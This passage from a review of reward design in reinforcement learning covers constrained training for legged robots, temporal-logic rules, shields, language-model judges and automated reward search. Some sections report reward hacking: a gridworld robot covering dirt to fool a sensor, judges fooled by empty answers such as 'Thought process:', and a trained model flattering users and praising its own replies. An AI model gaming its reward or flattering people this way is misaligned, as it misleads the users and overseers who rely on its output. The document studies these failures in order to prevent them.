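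The team trained controllers for seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Of the three reward weights, only the one on torque changed from robot to robot. Two of the controllers then ran on real four-legged robots, outdoors on stairs, slippery hills and slopes of about 32 degrees. In 25 minutes of recordings from one robot, its joints were outside their permitted angles 0.7% of the time, below the limit of 2.5%.

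Kim and colleagues tuned a reward function with 12 terms on one robot, then applied it to another that was twice as heavy. The second robot followed commands poorly, but a version that used constraints still worked after the same change. The sizes of the penalties depended on the robot's weight and build, so changing robots upset the balance between them. A limit on foot slip in metres per second means the same thing on any robot.

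The original robot, though, followed commands better when trained with the 12-term reward function. To match that performance, the team had to change both the formula for the command reward and two of the three weights.

Only one of these trials reports a count of design rounds, in an appendix. A simulated robot that had learned to run forward had three faults: its body touched the ground, its feet slipped, and it did not trot. With penalties, the team needed nine rounds of training to correct them, trying three weights for body contact (1, 100 and 10,000), then four for slipping and two for the gait. With constraints, it needed three rounds, one for each fault.

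The requirements also interact in this example. Adding the penalty for the wrong gait raised the average slip from 0.09 to 0.12 metres per second. Adding the gait constraint also raised the slip, from 0.05 to 0.09, but nobody had to correct this because the slip stayed under its limit of 0.1.

The difference between nine rounds and three is encouraging but weak evidence. The inventors of the constrained method acted as the designer in both cases, and they tested only one toy task. They also started each penalty at a weight that was far too small, and a designer who began at 1,000 would have needed fewer rounds.

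### Cutting off future reward

Kim and colleagues enforced their limits with a penalty that grows steeply as the robot gets close to one. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", found a simpler way. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, training reduces its reward for that step and for the rest of the episode by a fraction

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

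Here $c_i$ is the size of the violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation, and $p_i$ is the largest cut constraint $i$ can cause. With $p_i = 0.25$, a violation half as large as the recent maximum cuts the robot's remaining reward by 12.5%. The method needs only a few extra lines of code and no multipliers, and it handled more than 60 constraint terms at once.

The designer has to choose $p_i$. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for dangerous events such as collisions of the robot's body, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. When they set it to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, because it always broke some limit at the start of training and so never received any reward.

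The researchers tested the controllers on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The robot got past stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its own body in 79% of attempts, and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. It often would not climb the stairs sideways. When they made following the speed command a constraint instead of a reward, success rose to 91%, but torque violations also rose, to 1.7%.

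The designers enforced some rules only on flat ground, where the robot had to keep its body level and its hips within a narrow range. When these rules were active everywhere, success fell to 34%, because a robot can't climb onto a platform while keeping its body level. The designers had to know where each rule made sense, and using constraints doesn't provide that knowledge.

Other teams have adopted the approach. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) used it to avoid "difficult-to-tune reward penalties". *ECO* (2026) went back to Lagrange multipliers to limit a walking humanoid's energy use and keep its gait symmetrical.

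In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues used cut-offs on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They replaced the usual rewards for smooth movement with eight limits, a strict one for the upper body and a loose one for the legs on each of four quantities such as joint acceleration. The same limits worked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. The arms accelerated less than half as much as they did under a controller trained on smoothness rewards. When the robot carried a 1.2-kilogram weight, an operator had to step in for the comparison controller but not for the new one.

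Separate limits for the arms and legs may explain much of this gain. Panchal and colleagues also tried the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues with one set of limits for the whole body, and the real robot moved about as smoothly as it did with smoothness rewards. They did not test smoothness rewards with separate weights for the arms and legs, which would have been the fairest comparison.

Cutting reward for a broken limit also shrinks any penalties left in the reward function, as Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. If a robot loses 1 point for wasting power and breaks a limit at the same moment, a 25% cut reduces the penalty to 0.75, and a 100% cut removes it. The designer therefore has to rewrite every remaining penalty as a positive reward for doing the opposite.

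A four-legged robot with an arm has so far worked only in a simulation of the Moon, where it never broke a hard limit. Its developers describe the softer limits as strong preferences, because the best policy will violate them slightly whenever doing so gains more reward than it loses.

### The robot that hides the dirt

All these robots had limits on things that engineers already knew to measure. Osei (2026) applied constraints to reward hacking itself in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The robot's reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty.

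The robot trained on this reward covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying a piece when the episode ended. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

This is a penalty with a fixed weight and no threshold. It worked against covering dirt because Osei had built the loophole and knew what to penalise. The training also included 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its cleaning fell back towards the level of the unpenalised robot. The penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the robot apparently also needed examples to learn to clean.

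Osei proves that in this grid the sensor's count of cleaned squares always equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of penalised events. The retrained robot cleared three squares and delivered two pieces, so it incurred one penalty. It covered nothing, so it must have been carrying the third piece when time ran out. Osei still writes that both exploits had disappeared.

The discount factor may be part of the reason. The robot gains 1 point as soon as it picks up a piece, but the penalty comes only at the end of the episode. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for less than 1 point. Ignoring the shaping reward, a penalty would have to exceed 7 to outweigh a piece picked up on the first of the 40 steps. Osei's weight was therefore too low to prevent one of the two exploits, even though the task was small enough to analyse completely.

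Osei also suggests a hard cap on penalised events. This would guarantee that the sensor's count exceeds the number of deliveries by no more than the cap, but a robot could satisfy the cap by doing nothing.

### What still needs tuning

Each of these projects replaced some weights and left other settings to the designer.

| Study | What remains in the reward | Other settings chosen by hand | Tested on |
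|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 weights, one changed for each robot | Limits for 11 constraints, some changed for each robot; 2 settings for the penalty near a limit | 2 real robots |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Following speed commands, unless this is a constraint | Limits; size of the cuts; where each style rule applies | 1 real robot |
| Panchal and colleagues | 8 main weights | 8 limits; size of the cuts; 2 settings for the penalty near a limit | 1 real robot |
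| Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues | Rewards for reaching, stability, power and smoothness | Limits; size of the cuts | Simulation |
| Girgis and colleagues, driving | 5 weights taken from the benchmark | 3 thresholds; speed of the multipliers | Simulation |
| Girgis and colleagues, arithmetic | Answer length | 3 thresholds, one changed for each model size; speed of the multipliers | Test problems |
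| Osei | Sensor reward and shaping | Penalty weight; number and share of demonstrations | Small grid |

A limit in physical units is easier to discuss than a reward weight. Some limits come directly from a motor's data sheet, but others could be set only after an agent had been trained. Kim and colleagues used training logs to choose their limits on foot slip and unwanted body movement, and Panchal and colleagues measured an existing controller before setting theirs.

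Badly chosen enforcement settings can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight. Panchal and colleagues start cutting the reward when a joint reaches 70% of its limit. When they started at 50% instead, training collapsed and the robot broke the limits far more often. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used the same two enforcement settings for all seven robots.

None of the studies recorded working hours or had other designers try both methods. Kim and colleagues write that tuning the rewards for a legged robot often takes several months, but they don't say how long their 11 constraints took.

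## Rules written in logic or in plain language

The constraints that Roy, Girgis and colleagues proposed limit how often something happens, but many rules are about the order of events. For example, a character should fetch the key before it opens the door, or stop firing for good once the enemy has surrendered. A designer can turn such a rule into an indicator cost, but the indicator then needs a memory of past events, which somebody has to program for each rule. Temporal logic is a compact notation for rules about order, and software can build the memory from the formula. Designers can also write the rules in ordinary English and use a language model to judge whether the agent followed them.

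### Always, eventually, until

Computer scientists first used *linear temporal logic* (LTL) to check programs. A formula combines statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the character is in lava", with "and", "or", "not" and four operators: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three standard control tasks:

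- *Balance a pole on a moving cart:* G up. The pole is always up.
- *Drive a weak car out of a valley:* F goal. The car eventually reaches the goal.
- *Swing up a pendulum and keep it there:* F G up. From some moment on, the pendulum is always up.

The order of the operators matters. G F up would mean that the pendulum always comes up again later, so a pendulum that spins forever would satisfy it.

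The two rules about order are just as short. "No opening the door before fetching the key" becomes (¬door) U key, where ¬ means "not". "Never fire after a surrender" becomes G(surrender → G ¬fire), where the arrow means "if … then".

An agent with a linear temporal logic (LTL) objective learns to maximise the probability that its behaviour satisfies a formula. The designer can join several rules with "and" without weighting them. However, one step in lava counts the same as a thousand, and an agent that almost succeeds gets no credit.

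### A reward machine for a key and a door

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced *reward machines* in 2018. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task, with a reward for each move between stages. The machine for "fetch the key, then open the door, never touch lava" has four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs key | Character picks up the key | Has key | 0 |
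| Needs key | Character reaches the door | Needs key | 0 |
| Has key | Character opens the door | Finished | 1 |
| Needs key or has key | Character touches lava | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is, and the episode ends in "finished" or "failed".

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, and it knows only its position. It should go towards the key if it doesn't have it and towards the door if it does, but its position can be the same in both cases. The reward for reaching the door also depends on what happened earlier, so it is not a Markov reward.

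Giving the agent the machine's state as well as its own position solves both problems. "In the corridor, needs key" and "in the corridor, has key" are now different situations, and the current situation is enough to determine the reward and the best action, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train on the task. Recording the agent's previous action fixes the two-state example of Abel and colleagues in the same way, but here software can derive the extra memory from a formula.

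Tracking the machine's state makes the learning problem larger. A map of 100 squares becomes 200 situations while the task is unfinished. Ten errands that can be done in any order would need 1,024 machine states, one for each combination of finished and unfinished errands.

The machine has no weight for lava, but the discount factor can take its place. Suppose the character can take a shortcut of 20 steps with a 10% chance of touching lava, or a safe path of 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.122 = 0.109 and the safe path 0.042, so the agent takes the shortcut despite the word "never" in the rule. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe path is worth only slightly more than the shortcut, 0.740 compared with 0.736. Without discounting, the safe path is worth 1 and the shortcut 0.9, as the formula implies.

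### Goals without a deadline

Leaving out the discount factor causes a different problem. Yang and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a limited number of steps in an unknown environment. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions and on the accuracy required, but not on how the environment works. They proved that this is possible only for formulas that can always be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps. This excludes "eventually reach the goal" and "never touch lava", because an agent that hasn't yet reached the goal or touched lava may still do so later.

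The proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. Imagine a room with two buttons. One sends the character to the goal, and the other sends it to a cell it can never leave. Each press works with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. Until a press works, the agent can only guess which button is which. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

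$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For 90% confidence, that is 161 presses if $p$ is 1%, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no number of presses is certain to be enough.

A wrong guess matters so much because the task has no deadline. An agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to reach the goal eventually, however rarely the button works, while an agent that keeps pressing the wrong one never does. With a deadline of 100 steps and a $p$ of one in a million, even an agent pressing the right button would reach the goal only 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess would hardly matter. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes very late success almost worthless.

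When Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms, the agents needed many more samples as $p$ fell from 10% to 0.1%. They list several ways round the theorem:

- *Set a deadline.* Plain LTL is clumsy for this, since "for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, but other languages express deadlines briefly.
- *Use a discounted or otherwise relaxed version of the logic.* Yang and colleagues conjecture that several of these versions are learnable, but the designer has to choose the discount factor or another setting.
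- *Supply knowledge about the environment,* such as the smallest probability with which anything in it happens.
- *Accept the best guarantee available when time runs out,* which may be no guarantee at all.

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who needs a guarantee in an unfamiliar environment, but it matters less in applied projects such as games, where episodes usually have a time limit. It also doesn't favour rewards over logic in general, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, maximising an average reward over an endless future has the same difficulty.

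### Blocking actions as the agent runs

Training on a formula can make violations rare, but a *shield* can prevent them. While the agent runs, the shield tracks the rule's state and blocks any action that would break the rule or make a later violation unavoidable. It doesn't need a penalty weight. Shields only suit prohibitions, because blocking actions can't make a character look for a key.

How much information the shield needs depends on the rule. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that must not turn right twice in a row. A program can enforce this rule by storing the last action, without any information about the environment.

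Enforcing a rule against touching lava requires a model of the environment. If a running character slides two tiles before it stops, a shield that looks one step ahead will act too late. The model must include where the lava is and how far the character can slide, and if its value for that distance is too low, the guarantee fails. In the arena, the game's code could supply this information, but on a real robot, engineers would have to measure it and allow for errors.

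Blocking actions can also stop an agent from learning the best policy. Chen's rule against two right turns still lets the agent turn right in any given place on some visits, depending on how it got there, so it can learn what every action does. Chen contrasts this with a rule for a 4-by-4 grid that allows a move to the right only immediately after two moves up, which means the agent can never move right from the two bottom rows. Chen provides a test for whether a rule leaves the original best policy learnable, but it works only for fully known environments with no randomness.

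### How well people read and write formulas

Writing rules in logic would save little work if designers wrote the wrong formulas. Two researchers at Brown University began to suspect that people misunderstand LTL after a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then tested students who had taken lectures on LTL and researchers who had used it before, in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). Participants translated short English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added more groups, including experts at a symposium on temporal logic.

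| Group | People | Wrong formulas | Wrong English translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |
| Students of automated planning, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Students of automated planning, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium experts and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| Embedded-systems students, after reading a textbook | 31 | 66% | 48% |
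| Embedded-systems students, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The percentages are shares of answers. They are not strictly comparable between groups, because the questions differed and the experts and planning students also worked with a variant of LTL for behaviour that ends. Still, every group made more mistakes when writing formulas, which a designer has to do, than when explaining them.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always" (G). For example, the rule that a door must stay locked once an alarm has sounded is written G(alarm → G locked). Without the second G, the door has to be locked only while the alarm is sounding, so an agent could wait for the alarm to stop and then open the door. Many participants also thought that "x until y" allows y never to happen. Someone who thinks this would not realise that (¬door) U key requires the character to fetch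 the key.

Checking somebody else's rules is also hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied *signal temporal logic*, which adds numerical quantities and time limits. They showed 62 people the rules for a team in a simple capture-the-flag game and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants could answer yes, no, or that no plan could follow the rules. They were right 45% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Showing the rules as indented English or decision trees instead of formulas made no significant difference to their accuracy.

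When the rules allowed a loss, participants missed this more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A designer who checks a specification this way will miss the behaviour that an agent might exploit. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve accuracy by having some participants construct example paths before they answered. The 55 participants had longer formulas but only two possible answers, and averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups that constructed paths scored 66% and 67% and the control group 62%, which is not a significant difference. Muslimani and colleagues also found 65% when practitioners chose the better of two reward functions. The tasks are too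 different to compare directly, but these results give no sign that people can predict behaviour better from formulas than from reward functions.

### Getting a formula without writing one

Most of these participants worked without tools that show what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous traffic situations into STL, relied on a debugger that generates example behaviour for a formula. The researchers wrote a formula, compared the examples with what they meant, and revised the formula where the two differed. They found this useful even though they were trained in logic. Reward design follows the same kind of loop, but this process doesn't require training an agent in each round.

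Software can also find the formula from examples. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Rajarshi Roy, not the Roy of the constraint experiments), describe a program that asks the user only whether particular sequences of events are acceptable. In one example, a delivery robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pickup} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg\text{pickup}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{deliver})\big)$$

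The program keeps a list of all the formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the answers so far. It then looks for a sequence that one formula accepts and another rejects. For example, "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies the rule that a delivery must follow every pickup, but breaks the stricter rule above. The user rejects the sequence, and the program discards every formula that accepts it. The program found the right formula after 16 answers when the user gave a hint in plain English, and after 20 without the hint.

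Across 36 target formulas, the program needed on average fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. But the teacher was simulated and never gave a wrong answer. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (*Eventually, Understanding*, 2026) tested a similar idea on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, who chose among several candidate formulas by classifying sequences. The median number of classifications was 8 with three candidates and 13 with nine.

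Language models can propose candidate translations of plain-language requirements into logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of single attempts were correct. The models did worst on the two requirements about what is permitted and what is not, with success rates of 17% and 27%.

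One of these rules allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not prohibit it when either did. This is a worrying weakness for behaviour specifications, which consist largely of permissions and prohibitions.

A harder test gave much lower figures. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised system produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. General language models from 2024 did worse, with 15.4% at best.

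Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, argue that better translators alone won't solve the problem, because people leave out things they mean. In their system, a language model writes an STL formula and the software translates it back into English for the user to accept or correct. For the request that a projector room's blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes", the software translated one model's formula back as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the model replaced "eventually" with "always" in the formula.

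On 500 requirements written by experts, this feedback raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. A newer generation of models had not improved on the 89%. The weakest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, because it couldn't act on the corrections. This is the best evidence so far that designers can use temporal logic without learning it.

A correct formula can still be too weak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for specifications of computer programs in *SpecRL*. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, a program that always returns an enormous number also satisfies it. To measure this weakness, they generate wrong results and count how many the specification rejects. A designer could test rules for behaviour in the same way, by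 collecting episodes that should fail, including one in which the character stands still, and checking that the rules exclude them.

### A language model as judge

A rule written in logic needs a detector for every statement it contains, and nobody can write a simple one for "the reply is judgmental" or "the explanation is clear". Developers of language models therefore often use a second model to evaluate each output against rules written in plain language.

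An older approach kept the rules in logic. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) turns a language model's output into a controller and runs a model checker, a program that tests whether the controller can ever break a rule in a model of its environment. The feedback for training is the number or percentage of rules satisfied. Every rule counts equally, so a controller that breaks only the rule against collisions scores the same as one that breaks only a minor rule.

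*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used *rule-based rewards* to train models to respond safely. The method breaks the desired behaviour down into simple statements about a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it is judgmental", and a language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The reward is a weighted sum of these estimates plus an ordinary helpfulness score. The weights come from examples that the developers have ranked from ideal to unacceptable, so the developers don't have to choose the weights themselves. The method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback, on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe replies with not refusing harmless requests.

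A *rubric* is a marking scheme for one particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with each item labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained a model on the marks the judge gave using these rubrics. On HealthBench, a medical test, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on a single overall mark given without a rubric.

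If the reward is a weighted sum, each label needs a number. Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric has one essential item, telling the patient to call an ambulance, which is worth 1 point. Three important items are worth 0.7 each and two optional items are worth 0.3 each, for a total of 3.7. A reply that meets everything except the essential item scores 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73, while a reply that meets the essential item and one important item scores 1.7 / 3.7 = 0.46.

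The designer could raise the weight of the essential item, but would have to raise it again whenever the rubric gained minor items. Giving no reward unless the item is satisfied avoids this. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better than adding up the items. The judge then decides how much each item counts, so nobody can inspect the weights.

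### Fooling the judge

A judge that reads text can make mistakes that a program counting lava steps cannot. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some judges accepted answers containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", even though they had a reference solution to compare against. They discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model being trained began to produce only such openings. They made the judge much more resistant by training it on similar empty answers marked as wrong.

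Rubrics can fail in less obvious ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that their model learned to flatter the user at the start of a reply and to praise its own answer. They added a veto rubric to detect this, and a reply that failed it lost the reward it had earned on other rubrics. With a veto, they did not have to choose a penalty weight, but as with the runaway cars in Brodeur's project, they had to see the exploit before they could write the rule.

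OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and have trained models on written principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model chose between pairs of replies according to short principles, and these choices were used to train the reward model. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) first trained models on example replies that included reasoning about the text of the company's safety policies, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that could read those policies. The reward therefore favoured following the rules, unlike in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where models first learned rules and then earned reward for breaking them. OpenAI's researchers hid the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning so that the model would not learn to write reasoning just to get a higher score.

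## Software that proposes, checks or tunes the reward

Language models can also write the reward function itself. The reward is still a weighted sum of terms, but software writes and adjusts the code, much as multipliers set the weights in constrained training. Other tools score a reward function before training, or infer its weights from a person's judgments of which outcomes are better. If these tools work well enough, designers have less reason to switch to constraints.

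### A language model in the design loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the design loop to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one and measures the result by the task metric.
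3. It keeps the best reward function and lists how the task metric and each reward term changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, a total of 400 training runs. This was practical because their simulator ran on graphics processors, which can make training up to 1,000 times faster.

The list in step 3 helps because the task metric shows how well an agent did but not why. For example, if one term hardly changes during training, the agent is probably not learning from it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

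Eureka matched or beat human-written reward functions on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). The researchers who built the tasks had written those functions, so the standard was fairly high. However, in each search Eureka picked the best of 80 candidates using the same metric used in the final comparison. A person given 80 training runs might also have improved on the original functions.

Eureka did better still on a selection of the tasks when it started from the human-written function. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at building a reward from them. Practitioners' errors in Hungry Thirsty, where they only had to choose four numbers, fit this explanation.

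Eureka needs a task metric that a program can calculate. When the metric misses something, a person can take over step 3 and describe in words what should change. The researchers used this method to train a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of it beside the agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

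### Familiar mistakes

Reward functions written by software can fail in the same ways as those written by people. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards for grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, walking forever can earn up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points, twice as much as a goal worth 1.

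The model's first drafts still raised agents' average success rate on this puzzle from 2.3% with the plain sparse reward to 58.3%, although results varied greatly between runs. Up to three revisions raised it to 97.6%, close to the 100% for a hand-written reward. In a puzzle with lava, the plain reward did best, at 64.4%, compared with 38.2% for the first drafts and 54.4% after revision.

For revisions, the model received warnings such as "high reward but low success", which a simple program produced from a short trial run, and a general list of common mistakes. In another key puzzle, success was 11.5% when the model saw only the scores, 70.7% when it also had the list, and 86.7% when it had the warnings as well. Only the effect of the list was statistically clear. When Wang and colleagues included the list in the first prompt, revision made no clear difference in any of six comparisons (three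 models on two puzzles). Much of the benefit therefore came from the list, which people had written.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Eureka has many successors, which mostly change how the search uses earlier attempts. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges these attempts in a tree and selects which branch to extend. *MLREF* stores pieces of reward functions and recombines them in new weighted sums. Eureka revises the best reward function from the latest round even if an earlier one was better, so *R^2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best ones so far.

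Every team had used its own tasks, language model and training code, so nobody could tell which of these changes mattered. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that represents 14 published methods as settings of the same program. The researchers compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks, including opening drawers, feeding a patient and walking. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Every method had five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD, which is designed to train far fewer agents.

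Four of the six methods use the benchmark's own measure of success to pick the best candidate reward function. CARD writes only one reward function per round, so it has no candidates to rank, but it gives the benchmark score to the language model. The sixth method, RDA, does not use that score. It uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to rate how fully the agent completed the task, based on frames from a video of the agent.

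REvolve, which evolves separate groups of reward functions, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the agent that earned the highest return under its own reward function during training, instead of the final version
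- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success to score the candidates
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

Adding reward-engineering tips to the prompt did not clearly help. This differs from the result with the list of common mistakes, perhaps because a stronger model wrote the rewards here. Three ways of reusing the best reward function from any earlier round also made no clear difference, which casts some doubt on the reason for using a pool in *R^2E*.

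Next, the researchers looked for a better combination of simple choices. They started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one was clearly ahead. This recipe, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA, including having the language model describe its idea before writing the code and keeping the current reward function until a new one beats it. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking the candidates by the benchmark's signal instead of the video ratings.

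ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used for development. ERA-S was clearly better than REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly better than RDA. The researchers do not recommend either recipe as a finished method, because such a small search probably missed the best combination.

The searches replace a person's time with computing time. Each search trained 40 agents, which took roughly 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the humanoid tasks. *RF-Agent* likewise identifies repeated training as the main computational burden of such methods. Later rounds also brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights. Constrained training also adjusts weights, but within a single run, at least for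 terms that have a threshold.

### How the best agents behaved

Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained agents. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected someone to do the task. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

The humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, had the worst results. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's *reference reward*, the reward function that comes with the task. The raters judged all nine unnatural, scoring them 2 or lower on a five-point scale.

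Both the language model's reward functions and the reference reward contributed to the problem. The researchers programmed two humanoids by hand, one to hop while facing backwards and one to rock in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained agents. A search that selects by this reward therefore does not favour a normal walk.

In another task, a robot arm has to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That much force would cause a real patient severe pain.

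Two raters from the research team are too few to represent what people in general would accept. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). For the humanoids, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which left little room for disagreement. Unnatural success was less common overall, with low naturalness scores for 11 of the 75 clips that had high completion scores.

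Using a vision-language model as the judge would not solve the problem. For policies with low and medium benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings. For high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The sample is small, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the model becomes a less useful judge as agents improve. Neither people nor models can see from video how hard a robot is pressing, so the researchers recommend giving the judge such measurements as well.

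Automated search therefore removes much of the coding, but someone still has to specify which ways of doing the task are acceptable. A description such as "walk forward" leaves most of that out. The researchers expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between score and intended behaviour, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

### Scoring a reward function without training

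Other tools leave the design to a person and help with checking. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of example episodes. It extends the preference-order check from the driving papers to many comparisons at once, and like that check it requires no training run. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

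$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of episodes that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ those that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the episodes in each pair start the same way.

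In an example from the paper, a completed drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward function's ranking matches the person's in the other five of the six possible comparisons, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

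Lowering the return for a crash to −100 raises the coefficient to 1, because the careless driver now averages −1. But a driver who crashes on 9% of trips still averages 0.1, which is more than the parked car gets. A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward function gets the included comparisons right.

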